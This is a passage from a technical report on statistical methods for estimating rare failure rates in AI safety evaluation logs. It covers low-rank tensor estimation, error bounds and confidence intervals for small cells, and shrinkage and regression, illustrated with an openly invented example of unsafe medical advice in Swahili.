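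The opponent does better by creating as many uncertain positions as possible. In the construction that Tang and colleagues use for ℓ1 error, each type has its own pattern of high and low shares along the full length of the first axis. The types are separated only on the other axes. Each type then has about n/R outputs to cover p positions, or n/(Rp) outputs per position. The relative error of a position is one over the square root of this number, which gives the lower bound

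√(R × p / n)

For the table with 60 values per axis, two types and 20,000 outputs, this bound is about 0.077. It holds when the number of outputs in the log is at least a constant multiple of R × p and the rank is small compared with p. The bound has the same form as the two-way rate, so adding a third axis of the same length increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

### Turning an ℓ1 problem into a Frobenius problem

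An estimator with a small Frobenius error doesn't necessarily have a small ℓ1 error. The general inequality between them, known as Cauchy–Schwarz, is

ℓ1 error ≤ √(number of cells) × Frobenius error

For the 50 × 50 × 50 table, the square root of the number of cells is about 354. If the mass is nearly even, multiplying 354 by the Frobenius rate of 0.00009 gives 0.032, which matches the ℓ1 lower bound. If the heaviest fiber has a mass of 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.35, eleven times the lower bound. The inequality is loose in this case because the noise is concentrated in a few heavy fibers, while the factor of 354 gives every cell equal weight.

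Tang and colleagues fix this by changing the units of each cell. They multiply its count by a weight M, estimate the rescaled table, and then divide by M again. Dividing an error by M and applying the same inequality gives

ℓ1 error ≤ (Frobenius error of the rescaled table) × √(sum of 1/M² over all cells)

Good weights keep both factors small. Large weights on rare cells make the noise more even, but weights that are too large can magnify the noise in the rescaled table. Very small weights make the second factor large.

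If the evaluator knew every cell mass P, weighting the cells by 1/√P would make them about equally noisy, but it would generally destroy the low-rank structure that the estimator relies on. Tang and colleagues therefore make each weight a product of three numbers, one for the category, one for the language and one for the outcome. Multiplying a hidden type by these weights only rescales the entries in its three lists of shares, so a table made of R types is still a sum of R product-form tables.

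### Slice normalisation in the running example

The practical version takes its weights from the slice masses, which are the table's single-label totals. The weight of a label value is

1 / √(slice mass or 1/p, whichever is larger)

where p is the number of values on that axis. A cell's weight is the product of its three label weights.

| Slice | True mass | 1/p | Mass the rule uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
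| English | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Swahili | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| General prompts | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 1.83 |
| Medical prompts | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.83 |
| No harm | 0.99 | 0.167 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0.002 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2.45 |

The rule treats any slice with a mass below 1/p as if its mass were 1/p. Swahili has 1% of the traffic but gets the same weight as a language with 10%, and would still get that weight if its share were 0.01%. Unsafe medical advice gets the same weight as an outcome more than 80 times as common. Without this floor, the weights would be 10 for Swahili and 22 for unsafe medical advice.

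The floor prevents a nearly empty slice, whose few counts are mostly noise, from getting a very large weight. It weakens the ℓ1 inequality only slightly. The masses the rule uses add up to at most 2 on each axis, so the second factor is at most √8, or about 2.83, for any table with three axes. In the running example, this factor is 1.79, compared with 21.9 without rescaling.

The weights only partly even out the noise. Unsafe advice on Swahili medical prompts has a combined weight of 21.9, compared with 2.4 for harmless outputs on general English prompts. The standard errors of their counts are 1 and 54, so the weighted errors are about 22 and 128. After weighting, the English cell is still about six times as noisy as the Swahili cell, down from 54 times.

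### When slice totals are a good guide to fibers

Noise in the rescaled table depends on its fibers, but the evaluator sets the weights from slices. In a three-axis table, each fiber is where two slices cross, and if the labels were independent, the fiber's mass would be the product of the slices' masses. Tang and colleagues measure the worst departure from independence by ξ, the largest ratio of any fiber's mass to that product.

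In the small invented table above, the fiber for harmful outputs on medical prompts has a mass of 0.07. The medical slice has a mass of 0.33 and the harmful slice 0.10, so their product is 0.033, and the ratio of the fiber's mass to that product is about 2.1. No other fiber has a higher ratio, so ξ for the whole table is about 2.1.

When the sample is large enough and the fiber term is larger than the term for the biggest cell, the ℓ1 error of slice normalisation is at most of order √(ξRp/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If ξ is 2.1, this bound is about 1.5 times what it would be under independence. In two-way tables, ξ is always 1 because fibers and slices are the same.

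For a table with three axes, ξ is at most one divided by the share of the smallest hidden type. With four equally common types, ξ is at most 4, but if one type produces only 1% of the outputs, ξ could be as high as 100, which would make the error bound ten times as large. The method is therefore close to optimal when the types are reasonably balanced, but its guarantee is weaker when a type is rare.

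Tang and colleagues also study an ideal scaling they call the *oracle*, which bases each weight on the largest share that any hidden type gives to a label value. Using it requires at least rough knowledge of the types, so it serves mainly as a benchmark. For three axes, its proven ℓ1 error is on the order of R³√(p/n). At rank 4, the rank contributes a factor of 64, compared with 2 in the lower bound.

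### How the estimator finds the pattern

After the evaluator rescales the counts, the estimator looks for the main patterns along each axis. For the language axis of the running example, it arranges the table as a matrix with 10 rows, one per language, and 48 columns, one per combination of category and outcome. It then calculates a *Gram matrix*, a 10 × 10 table that compares every pair of languages. To compare English with Swahili, it multiplies their values column by column and adds the products. Pairs of languages with similar patterns get large entries relative to the size of the values in their rows.

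Noise inflates the diagonal of this matrix, where each language is compared with itself. Before rescaling, the expected product of two different counts is n(n − 1)PP′, which is almost exactly the product of their expected values. But the expected square of one count is its squared expected value plus its variance. A cell with an expected count of 1 has an expected square of about 2, half of which comes from noise. For the whole Swahili row, noise makes the diagonal entry about 3% too large, compared with 0.05% for English. The estimator therefore sets the whole diagonal to zero.

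It can then reconstruct the diagonal from the other entries, because low rank restricts what the diagonal can be. Suppose a 3 × 3 Gram matrix has rank one and its off-diagonal entries are 6, 8 and 12. The diagonal must then be 4, 9 and 16. The first entry, for example, is 6 × 8 / 12 = 4. Real data don't fit a low-rank matrix exactly, so a method called *HeteroPCA* estimates the diagonal iteratively. It finds the best low-rank approximation to the current matrix, replaces only the matrix's diagonal with that of the approximation, and repeats.

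This works badly if one pattern is much stronger than the others. *Deflated HeteroPCA* (Zhou and Chen, 2023) demonstrates this with matrices made of two patterns. As the stronger pattern grew, HeteroPCA and a simpler method that only deletes the diagonal both gave very inaccurate answers, even without noise. Deleting the diagonal removes part of the strong pattern, and the missing part can be larger than the entire weak pattern.

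*Deflated HeteroPCA* fixes this by recovering the patterns in groups of similar strength, starting with the strongest. Strengths within a group may differ by at most a factor of four, and a clear gap must separate the group from the next pattern. If four patterns had strengths of 100, 60, 2 and 1, the method would first use only the top two to repair the diagonal. It would then estimate all four from the repaired matrix, where the damage from the missing diagonal no longer obscures the weak pair.

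The estimator does this for each axis separately and gets a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of that axis's main patterns. It then improves each subspace using the other two. In a 50 × 50 × 50 table of rank 4, the matrix for one axis has 50 rows and 2,500 columns. Compressing each of the other axes to its four main patterns leaves 16 columns and removes most of the noise. A singular value decomposition of this smaller matrix gives a better subspace for the remaining axis.

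Finally, the estimator projects the rescaled counts onto all three subspaces, keeping only the part of the table that the patterns can reproduce. The 125,000 cells then depend on a core of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 numbers and the three sets of patterns. Dividing by n and undoing the weights gives the estimated cell masses.

Some estimates may be negative, and the full set may not add up to one. To correct this, the evaluator can subtract the same amount from every cell and replace negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the total is one. Tang and colleagues prove that this never increases the Frobenius error and at most doubles the ℓ1 error. However, if the amount is positive, every cell whose estimate is smaller than that amount becomes zero.

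### Simulations

Tang and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated tables with 50 values per axis and four equally common hidden types. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of outputs. In another, they fixed the number at 200,000, an average of 1.6 per cell, and varied how unevenly the mass was distributed. They repeated each setting 50 times.

The estimator without rescaling had clearly lower Frobenius error than direct counting in every setting tested. Its error divided by √(RF/n) stayed nearly constant as the sample size and the unevenness changed, as the theory predicts.

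For ℓ1 error, they compared five methods:

- direct counting
- the oracle scaling, calculated from the true types
- the oracle scaling, calculated from types estimated by alternating least squares
- slice normalisation with the true slice masses
- slice normalisation with slice masses estimated from the same counts.

Slice normalisation performed almost identically with true and estimated masses, which is encouraging because an evaluator has only the estimates. The true oracle was slightly better at rank 4, and all three methods clearly beat counting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical ℓ1 rates at 200,000 outputs are about 0.03 for a low-rank method and 0.79 for counting.

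The version with alternating least squares failed. That method estimates the types by fixing the patterns on two axes, solving for the third, and repeating this for each axis in turn. Its errors were too large to fit on the main plot, and they grew as the mass became more uneven. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven noise. Ordinary least squares weights every cell's squared error equally, so random variation in the largest cells can dominate the fit. An evaluator who applied a general-purpose tensor decomposition to raw safety counts could have the same problem.

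Another experiment used tables with 60 to 120 values per axis (p) and ranks (R) from 2 to 8. The number of outputs was 120 × p × R, so in theory the ℓ1 error should be the same for every size and rank. The errors stayed roughly constant as the axes got longer. At higher ranks, slice normalisation became more accurate than the oracle, which fits the theory that the oracle's error depends more heavily on rank.

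These results are good evidence that the rates describe real behaviour at feasible sample sizes. But the simulated types were equally common, and each spread its mass over all the values on every axis, so the experiments didn't test a type that was rare or confined to a few cells. Both measures of error also cover the whole table.

### Conditions and open problems

The theorems bound the error only if every pattern is strong enough to stand out from the noise, and they give no bound below that threshold. Tang and colleagues measure strength by the smallest nonzero singular value across the table's three matrix layouts. For a fixed table of expected counts, this value grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows roughly in proportion to √n. A log four times as large therefore roughly doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, so any fixed pattern eventually passes the threshold as the log grows.

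The threshold may be higher than it needs to be. In a table with three axes of p values each and similar expected counts in every cell, the weakest pattern must have a strength on the order of p, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Earlier results for independent noise required only p^(3/4). For p = 50, these rates are 50 and about 19. The difference arises because dependent counts are hard to handle in the proof, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

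The patterns also have to be *incoherent*, meaning that no single label value accounts for too much of a pattern. A pattern shared by many languages can meet this condition, but a pattern found in only one language violates it as much as possible. The condition is necessary because the estimator discards the diagonal of the Gram matrix. If a pattern involves only one language, all the evidence for it in that matrix is on the diagonal and can't be recovered from the other entries. The tables in the lower-bound proofs are also incoherent, so the condition doesn't reduce the best achievable rate.

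Matching upper and lower bounds can make a method sound more widely applicable than it is. The lower bounds apply to every possible method, however slow, but the upper bounds apply to one fast algorithm, and only when the signal is strong enough. Tang and colleagues leave open whether another fast method could succeed with weaker signals, or whether any method that did so would need too much computation to be practical.

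The proofs also cover a slightly different procedure from the one in the main simulations. The procedure in the proofs divides the outputs at random into three parts, one to find the initial subspaces, one to refine them and one for the final projection. This makes the three steps independent, which simplifies the mathematics, but leaves each step with only a third of the data. In a comparison on 30 × 30 × 30 tables with 10,000 to 1,000,000 outputs, using all the data at every step consistently gave smaller errors, but no theory for that version exists yet. The theorem for estimated slice weights also assumes a separate pilot sample, whereas the simulations used the same counts twice.

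Finally, the evaluator has to supply the rank. Tang and colleagues assume that the table has exactly the rank supplied. Xu and colleagues allow for a mismatch by adding a term to their error bound for the distance between the true pattern and the nearest pattern of the chosen rank. In one of their examples, a smooth function of two variables, that distance is 14% of the function's size at rank one and 2.2% at rank three. Choosing the rank from the data is still an open problem for multinomial tables, and existing procedures that assume equal noise in every cell may give a poor choice.

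## Do these guarantees hold for the rare cells of an evaluation table?

The guarantees mostly don't hold for rare cells. They limit the error of a whole table, and in a safety log nearly all of that error comes from common, harmless cells. Applying the published formulas to the invented log of 20,000 outputs shows how large the gap is. The resulting figures were calculated for this report and leave out constants and logarithmic factors except where noted, so only their rough size matters.

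### A small total error can hide every failure

The best possible rate for the ℓ1 error is √(R × p / n), where R is the number of types, p is the length of the longest axis and n is the number of outputs. With three types, ten languages and 20,000 outputs, this is 0.039, almost four times the total mass of all the failures in the running example (0.01).

Suppose a method reports zero for all 400 harm cells, adds their combined mass of 0.01 to the harmless cells, and gets everything else right. Its ℓ1 error is 0.02, about half the 0.039 that the guarantee allows, so a table showing a model that never fails would satisfy the guarantee. Moving only the Swahili medical cell's mass to other cells would produce an ℓ1 error of 0.0001, and the ℓ1 rate doesn't fall that low until the log has three billion outputs.

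Frobenius error is even less sensitive to rare cells. Because the cell masses sum to one, adding up the expected squared errors of direct counting, P(1 − P)/n, gives

expected squared Frobenius error = (1 − sum of P²) / n

In the running example, the sum of P² is 0.059, so the root-mean-square error is √(0.941/20,000), or 0.00686. The 400 harm cells contribute about 1% of the squared error. If the evaluator counted the harmless cells as usual but entered zero for every harm cell, the root-mean-square error would rise to 0.00691.

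### Low rank may not reduce the Frobenius error

In the running example, the heaviest fiber has mass F = 0.594. With three types, the minimax Frobenius rate √(R × F / n) is then 0.0094, which is larger than the 0.0069 from plain counting. The full upper bound is even larger, about 0.016, because in this small table the term for the biggest cell exceeds the term for the heaviest fiber.

A low-rank estimate could still beat counting on this log. The comparison is too close to settle using rates without constants, and when the upper bound is above the counting error, the actual error could be on either side of it. The matching lower bound doesn't settle the question either, because Tang and colleagues prove it only for tables in which R × F is at most a small constant, and here R × F is 1.8.

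The guarantees tend to look worse once their constants are written out. *Low-rank matrix completion and denoising under Poisson noise* (2019) gives a bound for two-way multinomial tables and shows most of its constants. The bound is useful when no row or column has a much larger total than average, but English has six times the traffic of an average language, and "no harm" is nearly six times as common as an average outcome. For the 10 × 6 table of languages and outcomes at rank one, the main term of the bound is 0.10, while direct counting has an error of 0.0056.

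### Is the interaction strong enough to find?

The interaction in the Swahili medical cell adds a pattern with a strength of about 0.00005 to a table whose main pattern has a strength of 0.24. The theorem for the unscaled estimator requires the weakest pattern to exceed a sum of three noise terms. One of them is the fourth root of F divided by √n, and this term alone gives

0.594^(1/4) / √n ≤ 0.00005, so n ≥ 300 million

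Direct counting reaches a 10% relative error with two million outputs. Slice normalisation narrows the gap by giving the cell a weight of 21.9, which raises the interaction's strength to about 0.001. The corresponding term in its theorem then requires about 50 million outputs.

The method might still work when this condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. But with 20,000 outputs, the random errors in the 60 medical cells have a combined size of √(0.1/20,000), or 0.0022, which is 45 times the strength of the interaction. A second pattern fitted to these data would probably reflect chance variation among harmless answers rather than the interaction.

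It is better to analyse only the failures. Given the total number of failures, their counts across the cells are still multinomial. One in 200 failures is in the Swahili medical cell, so the interaction's strength rises to about 0.005, while the mass of the heaviest fiber drops to 0.18. The same noise term then requires about 17,000 failures, or 1.7 million outputs, which is close to the number required for counting.

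But with only 200 failures, the ℓ1 rate for this smaller table is 0.39. An error that large could put about a fifth of the failures in the wrong cells, and the Swahili medical cell holds only 0.5% of the failures. The evaluator also needs the full log to convert the estimated shares into failure rates.

### Which assumptions fail, and what survives

The theorems assume independent draws and don't cover clustered data, but draws in real logs are often dependent. A rough fix is to divide n by the design effect, so a design effect of 4 would double all of the rates above.

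A quota design breaks the **multinomial sampling** assumption by fixing the size of each prompt group, but the table may keep its low rank. Switching from traffic shares to quotas multiplies each group by its quota share divided by its traffic share. If every multiplier is a number for the category times a number for the language, the rank can't rise, for the same reason that Tang and colleagues' weights preserve it. Equal quotas in the running example meet this condition because category and language are independent there. The joint exercise does not meet it because its Cantonese test covered only two of the five categories.

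Quotas also remove most of the noise that the Frobenius theorem allows for. With 250 prompts in each of the 80 groups, counting has a Frobenius error of 0.001. A random sample of 20,000 outputs from the same evenly spread table would have an error of 0.007, nearly all of it from chance variation in the group sizes.

**Incoherence** requires that no single label account for too much of a pattern. On a scale where 1 means one label accounts for the whole pattern, English scores 0.97 on the main language pattern, and "no harm" scores over 0.9999 on the main outcome pattern. Slice normalisation reduces the English score to 0.87 but hardly changes the "no harm" score.

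This matters in practice because the algorithm deletes the diagonal of its Gram matrix. On the outcome axis, that diagonal holds almost all the information about the 19,800 harmless outputs. The algorithm then has to rebuild the diagonal from comparisons between harm types with about 40 cases each.

**Large dimensions.** The error bound in the theorems contains a multiplier τ of at least 2. The chance that the bound fails is roughly a constant divided by p^(τ − 1). With ten languages (p = 10) and τ = 2, this chance is a tenth of the constant, whose value is unspecified. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would have a 10% chance of failing. Tang and colleagues' simulations used axes with at least 30 values, whereas the running example has axes of 8, 10 and 6.

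**Known rank.** In *Statistical Inference for Low-Rank Tensors*, Agterberg and Zhang (2024) suggest choosing the rank by calculating the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix without its diagonal and finding where they drop sharply. These eigenvalues depend on the square of a pattern's strength. In the complete Gram matrix, the interaction's eigenvalue would be about 24 million times smaller than the main one, and removing the diagonal deletes most of what is left. An evaluator following this advice would choose rank one and get the product estimate, which is 25 times too low for the Swahili medical cell.

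When a failure pattern covers many prompt groups, pooling their cases reduces the noise whether or not these theorems apply. But the evaluator can't rely on the theorems to predict the size of the improvement.

### Why a worst-case rate is not an error bar

Suppose two evaluators each have 20,000 outputs and a table of the same shape and rank. The minimax ℓ1 rate is the same for both, even if one log contains four failures among 20 Swahili medical prompts and the other contains none. Their error bars should differ, because an error bar describes the uncertainty left by the observed counts.

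López, Prasadan and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Efficient and Non-Asymptotic Multiway Inference*, contrast minimax bounds with the *Cramér–Rao bound*. The latter is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have at one particular table, so it is closer to what an evaluator needs. For a single failure rate estimated on its own, it is q(1 − q)/m, the same as the variance of direct counting. Any unbiased method that uses only the 20 Swahili medical prompts therefore has a standard error of at least 4.9 percentage points when the true rate is 5%.

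For a low-rank table the bound can be smaller, because other cells also provide information. Calculating it requires the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with each parameter. *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (2025) derives the Fisher information for tables of Poisson counts. In principle, an evaluator could use it to get an approximate standard error for each fitted cell, but this would be valid only if the chosen rank was right.

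López and colleagues prove that for rank-one tables, the error in their estimates of the separate category, language and outcome patterns is within constant and logarithmic factors of the Cramér–Rao bound. In their experiments at ranks two and five, the average error was noticeably above the bound, partly because some runs went badly wrong.

They also bound the error of the whole table at any rank, assuming independent Poisson counts whose expected values lie between two positive limits, a lower limit β and an upper limit α. The bound on the Frobenius error, measured in counts, is proportional to

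(α + 1)² / (β + 1)

This factor is 4.5 when expected counts are between 1 and 2, as in their rank-one experiments. In the running log, expected counts range from 0.04 to 3,564, so the factor is about 12 million and the bound is useless, since the whole log has only 20,000 outputs. Keeping only the harm cells lowers the largest expected count to 7.2 and the factor to 65, but direct counting already has a Frobenius error of about 14 counts in those cells.

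### A guarantee for the largest error

One way to protect individual cells is to bound the largest absolute error anywhere in the table, called the *largest-cell error* or ℓ∞ error. Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz (2026), in *Improved Distribution Estimation in ℓ∞*, prove that with direct counting from n samples, the average of this error is at worst proportional to 1/√n, however many cells there are. Up to a constant factor, the hardest case is a table with two equally likely cells.

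They also provide a bound that an evaluator can calculate from the counts alone, whereas the tightest bound in *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (Kontorovich and Painsky, 2024) depended on the unknown true masses. Both bounds use the largest P(1 − P) in the table. Both also rank the cells by mass and multiply each cell's P(1 − P) by the logarithm of its rank plus one, because a table with many cells has more chances to produce a large error.

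For the running log, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 0.013 with 95% confidence if the evaluator knows the true masses, and about 0.02 with 89% confidence if the evaluator has only the counts. Both figures exceed the total mass of all the failures. The bound is valid for the Swahili medical cell, but harmless English outputs determine its size.

Another theorem in the same paper splits the largest error in any cell into a part from ordinary variation in common cells and a part from chance counts in rare ones. Ignoring constants, the two parts are about 0.0026 and 0.0003 in the running example. Even the smaller part, from rare cells, is six times the mass of the Swahili medical cell. A bound on absolute error that applies equally to every cell will be too loose for the rarest ones unless the log is very large.

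### Why nobody can guarantee the relative error of every cell

A guarantee that every estimate is within, say, 50% of the true value would be more useful. No method can provide one, and comparing two tables shows why.

In table A, the labels are independent, and a log contains an average of 0.04 cases of unsafe advice on Swahili medical prompts. Table B is the running example, with one expected case. A log has no such cases 96% of the time under table A and 37% of the time under table B. The rest of the log looks almost the same under both tables.

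A method must still give an estimate when a log contains no cases. The rate is about 0.000002 in table A and about 0.00005, or 25 times higher, in table B. No single estimate is within 50% of both rates, so every method fails either on table A in nearly all logs or on table B in more than a third of them.

Assuming low rank doesn't solve this problem, because table A has rank one and table B is very close to rank two. An evaluator could rule out table B by requiring rank one, but that would mean assuming that the dangerous interaction doesn't exist.

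A relative guarantee is possible for cells with enough expected cases. But in the running example, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected cases, and only 16 of the 480 cells have that many, all of them harmless. For the other cells, the evaluator can still give an upper limit.

### Intervals for single cells

The most promising results give a separate confidence interval for each cell of a low-rank table. Farias, Li and Peng (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification For Low-Rank Matrix Completion With Heterogeneous and Sub-Exponential Noise*, derive them for two-way tables, including tables of Poisson counts. At rank one, with every cell observed, the variance of an estimated count is

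M × (u × U + v × V)

where M is the cell's expected count, u and v are the row's and column's values in the main pattern (scaled so that the squares along each axis sum to one), and U and V are the sums of the cubes of those values along each axis.

In the table of languages by outcomes, the expected number of cases of unsafe medical advice in Swahili, across all prompt categories, would be 0.4 if the labels were independent. The Swahili value in the language pattern is 0.016, the value for unsafe medical advice in the outcome pattern is 0.002, and the sums of cubes are 0.93 and 1. The standard error for this one cell is then 0.08, or 21% of the expected count, compared with 158% for direct counting.

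However, it depends on the rank being right, as does the interval for the product estimate. An estimate of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.56, but the interaction raises the true expected count to 1.36, which is outside that interval.

For tables with three axes, *Uncertainty quantification for nonconvex tensor completion* (2020) constructs intervals for single entries that adapt to uneven noise. Agterberg and Zhang do the same for a Tucker model. They show that the error of an estimated cell is approximately the sum of three terms, one per axis. For the Swahili medical cell, the terms come from the noise in the medical slice, the Swahili slice and the slice for unsafe medical advice. Each term gives more weight to the cells that the fitted patterns link most closely to the target. To estimate the variance, the method squares the differences between the observed and fitted values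 in those slices, multiplies each by its squared weight and adds them up. The square root of the sum is the cell's standard error.

The proof requires that the noise is independent, that the axes are long and of similar length, and that the noise levels of all cells are within a constant factor of one another. In the running log, however, the standard errors of the counts range from 0.2 to 54.

The guarantees also require the fitted patterns to involve the target cell strongly enough. With one type and ten values per axis, the sum of certain squared pattern weights must be much greater than 0.0023, but for the Swahili medical cell it is 0.000017. The intervals are therefore least trustworthy in the cells where a safety evaluator most wants them.

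Agterberg and Zhang also bound the largest error in any cell without requiring similar noise levels. If their other conditions held, the main term of this bound would be about 0.0004 in the running example, eight times the mass of the Swahili medical cell.

*Statistical Inference in Tensor Completion* (Ma and Xia, 2024) extends the approach to any weighted sum of cells, so an evaluator could compare two languages or add up a harm across several prompt categories. The method starts from a rough estimate, corrects its bias and then refits the low-rank patterns once. It can handle uneven noise and cells with no data, but it assumes that the observed cells are a uniform random sample of the table, so the joint exercise's incomplete Cantonese results wouldn't qualify. It also requires the cell or sum being estimated to overlap sufficiently with the fitted patterns. With one type, the Swahili medical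 cell has only about 3% of the benchmark overlap used in that condition.

Not all recent methods allow for uneven noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Noisy Low-tubal-rank Tensor Completion* (2026) estimates a single noise variance from the differences between observed and fitted values. In the running log, this would give every cell a standard deviation of about 6 counts, but the correct values are about 1 for the Swahili medical cell and 54 for harmless answers to general English prompts.

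Even for two-way tables, the bell-curve approximation used by Farias and colleagues fails in cells with very small standard errors. They say that describing the uncertainty in those cells would require a more detailed analysis of the error, which they leave as an open question.

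## Can shrinkage and regression narrow the error bars of small cells without hiding a bad one?

Shrinkage and regression can narrow the error bars considerably, but a bad cell stays visible only if the method's assumptions allow for cells that differ sharply from the rest. *Shrinkage* pulls a small cell's observed failure rate towards a rate predicted from other cells. Unlike the product estimate for independent labels, it also uses the cell's own count, which gets more weight as the cell grows.

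### Three failures in 20 prompts

The beta-binomial model is the simplest form of shrinkage. Each group has its own failure rate, and the rates of all the groups come from one beta distribution, which serves as the prior. The prior has a mean, μ, and a strength, s, which works like a number of imaginary prompts. If a group has x failures in m prompts, the pooled estimate is

(x + s × μ) / (m + s)

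Suppose groups fail 1% of the time on average, and one group has 3 failures in 20 prompts. A prior worth 20 prompts gives an estimated failure rate of (3 + 0.2) / 40, or 8%. A prior worth 1,000 prompts gives (3 + 10) / 1,020, or 1.3%.

| | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling (exact interval) | 100% | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| Prior strength 20 | 50% | 8.0% | 1.8% to 18% |
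| Prior strength 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.0% |

Both priors narrow the interval, but only the weaker one leaves the group's estimate high enough to serve as a warning. A developer who investigates every group with a pooled estimate above 5% would investigate this one at any prior strength below 50.

Choosing a shrinkage strength means assuming how much groups differ. At a strength of 1,000, 95% of groups have true rates between 0.5% and 1.7%, so three failures in 20 prompts can only be bad luck. At a strength of 20, about one group in 19 has a true rate above 5%, so a bad group is a reasonable explanation. Bad luck is still plausible, because a group with a true rate of 1% has three or more failures in 20 prompts about once in 1,000 samples, and a table of 80 such groups would contain at least one result like that about 8% of the time.

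With enough data, a group's own results outweigh even the strong prior. If the group had 300 failures in 2,000 prompts, the pooled estimate at a strength of 1,000 would be 10.3%. The risk of hiding a high failure rate is greatest in small groups, which are the ones that need pooling most.

### Where the prior comes from

An evaluator who doesn't want to borrow information from other groups can use a uniform prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on Bayesian evaluation of language models, treats this as the conservative starting point. It warns that more informative priors can introduce hidden bias unless evaluators choose and report them carefully.

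The usual alternative is to estimate the prior from the groups themselves. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a separate beta distribution to each domain of use, so the estimate for a subdomain with few observations draws on other subdomains in the same domain but not on other domains. If Swahili were a domain, the estimated failure rate for its medical prompts would move towards the rate for other Swahili prompts, and the English results would not affect it.

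Estimating one prior for all groups works badly when a single group is the problem. In the running example, 79 prompt groups have a rate of unsafe medical advice just under 0.2%, and the Swahili medical group has a rate of 5%. An evaluator who knew all 80 true rates could choose the beta prior with the same mean and variance. If every group counts equally, the prior's strength is about 90, and one failure in 20 Swahili medical prompts gives a pooled estimate of 1.1%. If groups are weighted by traffic, the strength is about 860 and the estimate is 0.3%. Both estimates are far below 5%, and a real evaluator would have to estimate the strength from about 40 cases.

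Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an example in which the prior practically decides the result. They simulated two models on three question-answering tasks, the smallest with 200 questions, of which model A got 100 right and model B got 115. Their bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero. They then gave each model a prior equivalent to 4,000 answers, centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, and correctly concluded that B was better. But with these priors, B could have got all 200 questions wrong and still had a pooled accuracy of about 50% on that task, the same as A.

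A mixture of two beta distributions handles an outlier better. Suppose 98% of groups come from the prior with a mean of 1% and a strength of 1,000, and 2% come from another with a mean of 10% and a strength of 10. Three failures in 20 are about 90 times as likely under the second distribution, so the probability that the group belongs to it rises from 2% to 65%, and the pooled estimate is 9.1%. After only one failure in 20, the probability is 3% and the estimate is 1.2%. The mixture therefore pulls a group's estimate close to 1% when the evidence of a problem is weak, but much less when it is strong, which is roughly what an evaluator wants. But a table with one bad group provides little information about what share of groups are bad, so that share has to come from earlier evaluations or from judgement.

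### Beta mixtures for repeated answers

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit beta mixtures to repeated answers from language models. Each question has its own success probability, and the mixture describes how those probabilities vary across a benchmark. Among other quantities, they estimate the probability that all k answers to a question are correct. The safety equivalent is the probability that a prompt draws no harmful answer in k attempts.

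Plain counting is badly biased when k is larger than the number of answers collected. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, five answers will all be safe in 90% of samples. Counting then gives a failure rate of zero, and therefore a 100% chance that k = 60 answers would all be safe, when the true chance is 30%.

Tironi and colleagues used 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded answers per question. They estimated two measures for k = 60 from five answers per question and compared the results with estimates from all 80. The average errors in percentage points were as follows.

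| Benchmarks | Questions | Counting | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30 to 53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The gain was largest with 3,600 questions, probably in part because a distribution is easier to learn from many questions than from 30, but the models and the difficulty also differed. On these science questions, the selection rule always chose a single beta distribution, so the improvement there didn't depend on using a mixture. Once the number of answers reached k, the standard unbiased formulas were more accurate than the mixture in every comparison.

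The method also produces confidence intervals. For 20 models on a 30-question mathematics test, with five answers per question, every interval contained the 80-answer reference value, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The failure rate on a group of 20 Swahili medical prompts would be at least as hard to estimate. The paper also tested only reasoning benchmarks, where failures are common.

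### Regression on the labels

Shrinking every group towards the same average wastes information. If answers in Swahili and answers to medical questions are both worse than average, then the best guess for Swahili medical prompts should be worse than average too. The *structured regression* of Herlihy and colleagues builds this into the prediction:

predicted rate = baseline + effect of each label + the group's own deviation

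The fit minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the squared gap between each group's predicted and observed rate, divided by the variance of the observed rate. The other is a penalty, λ, times the sum of the absolute values of all the effects and deviations. This penalty, called the *lasso*, sets many of them to exactly zero.

When λ is zero, the group deviations reproduce the raw rates, and when it is very large, every group gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, predict each part from the other nine, and keep the λ with the smallest error.

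Their main test used hospital records of diabetes patients, grouped by race, age and sex. The regression had 10 indicators for single attributes, 32 for the subgroups and seven other variables, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. The raw rate for Hispanic women over 80 uses only six of the 5,000 sampled patients. The regression also uses the other women, the other patients over 80 and the other Hispanic patients. The six patients' deviation stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

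The researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the true population and drew 20 samples of 5,000. They compared their method, structured regression, with raw rates, two older forms of shrinkage (James–Stein and empirical Bayes) and a Bayesian regression called model-based metrics. Across six performance measures, structured regression and the two older forms of shrinkage had much smaller average errors than raw rates and model-based metrics, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three were close, though structured regression tended to do best in the small groups and empirical Bayes was slightly better in the large ones.

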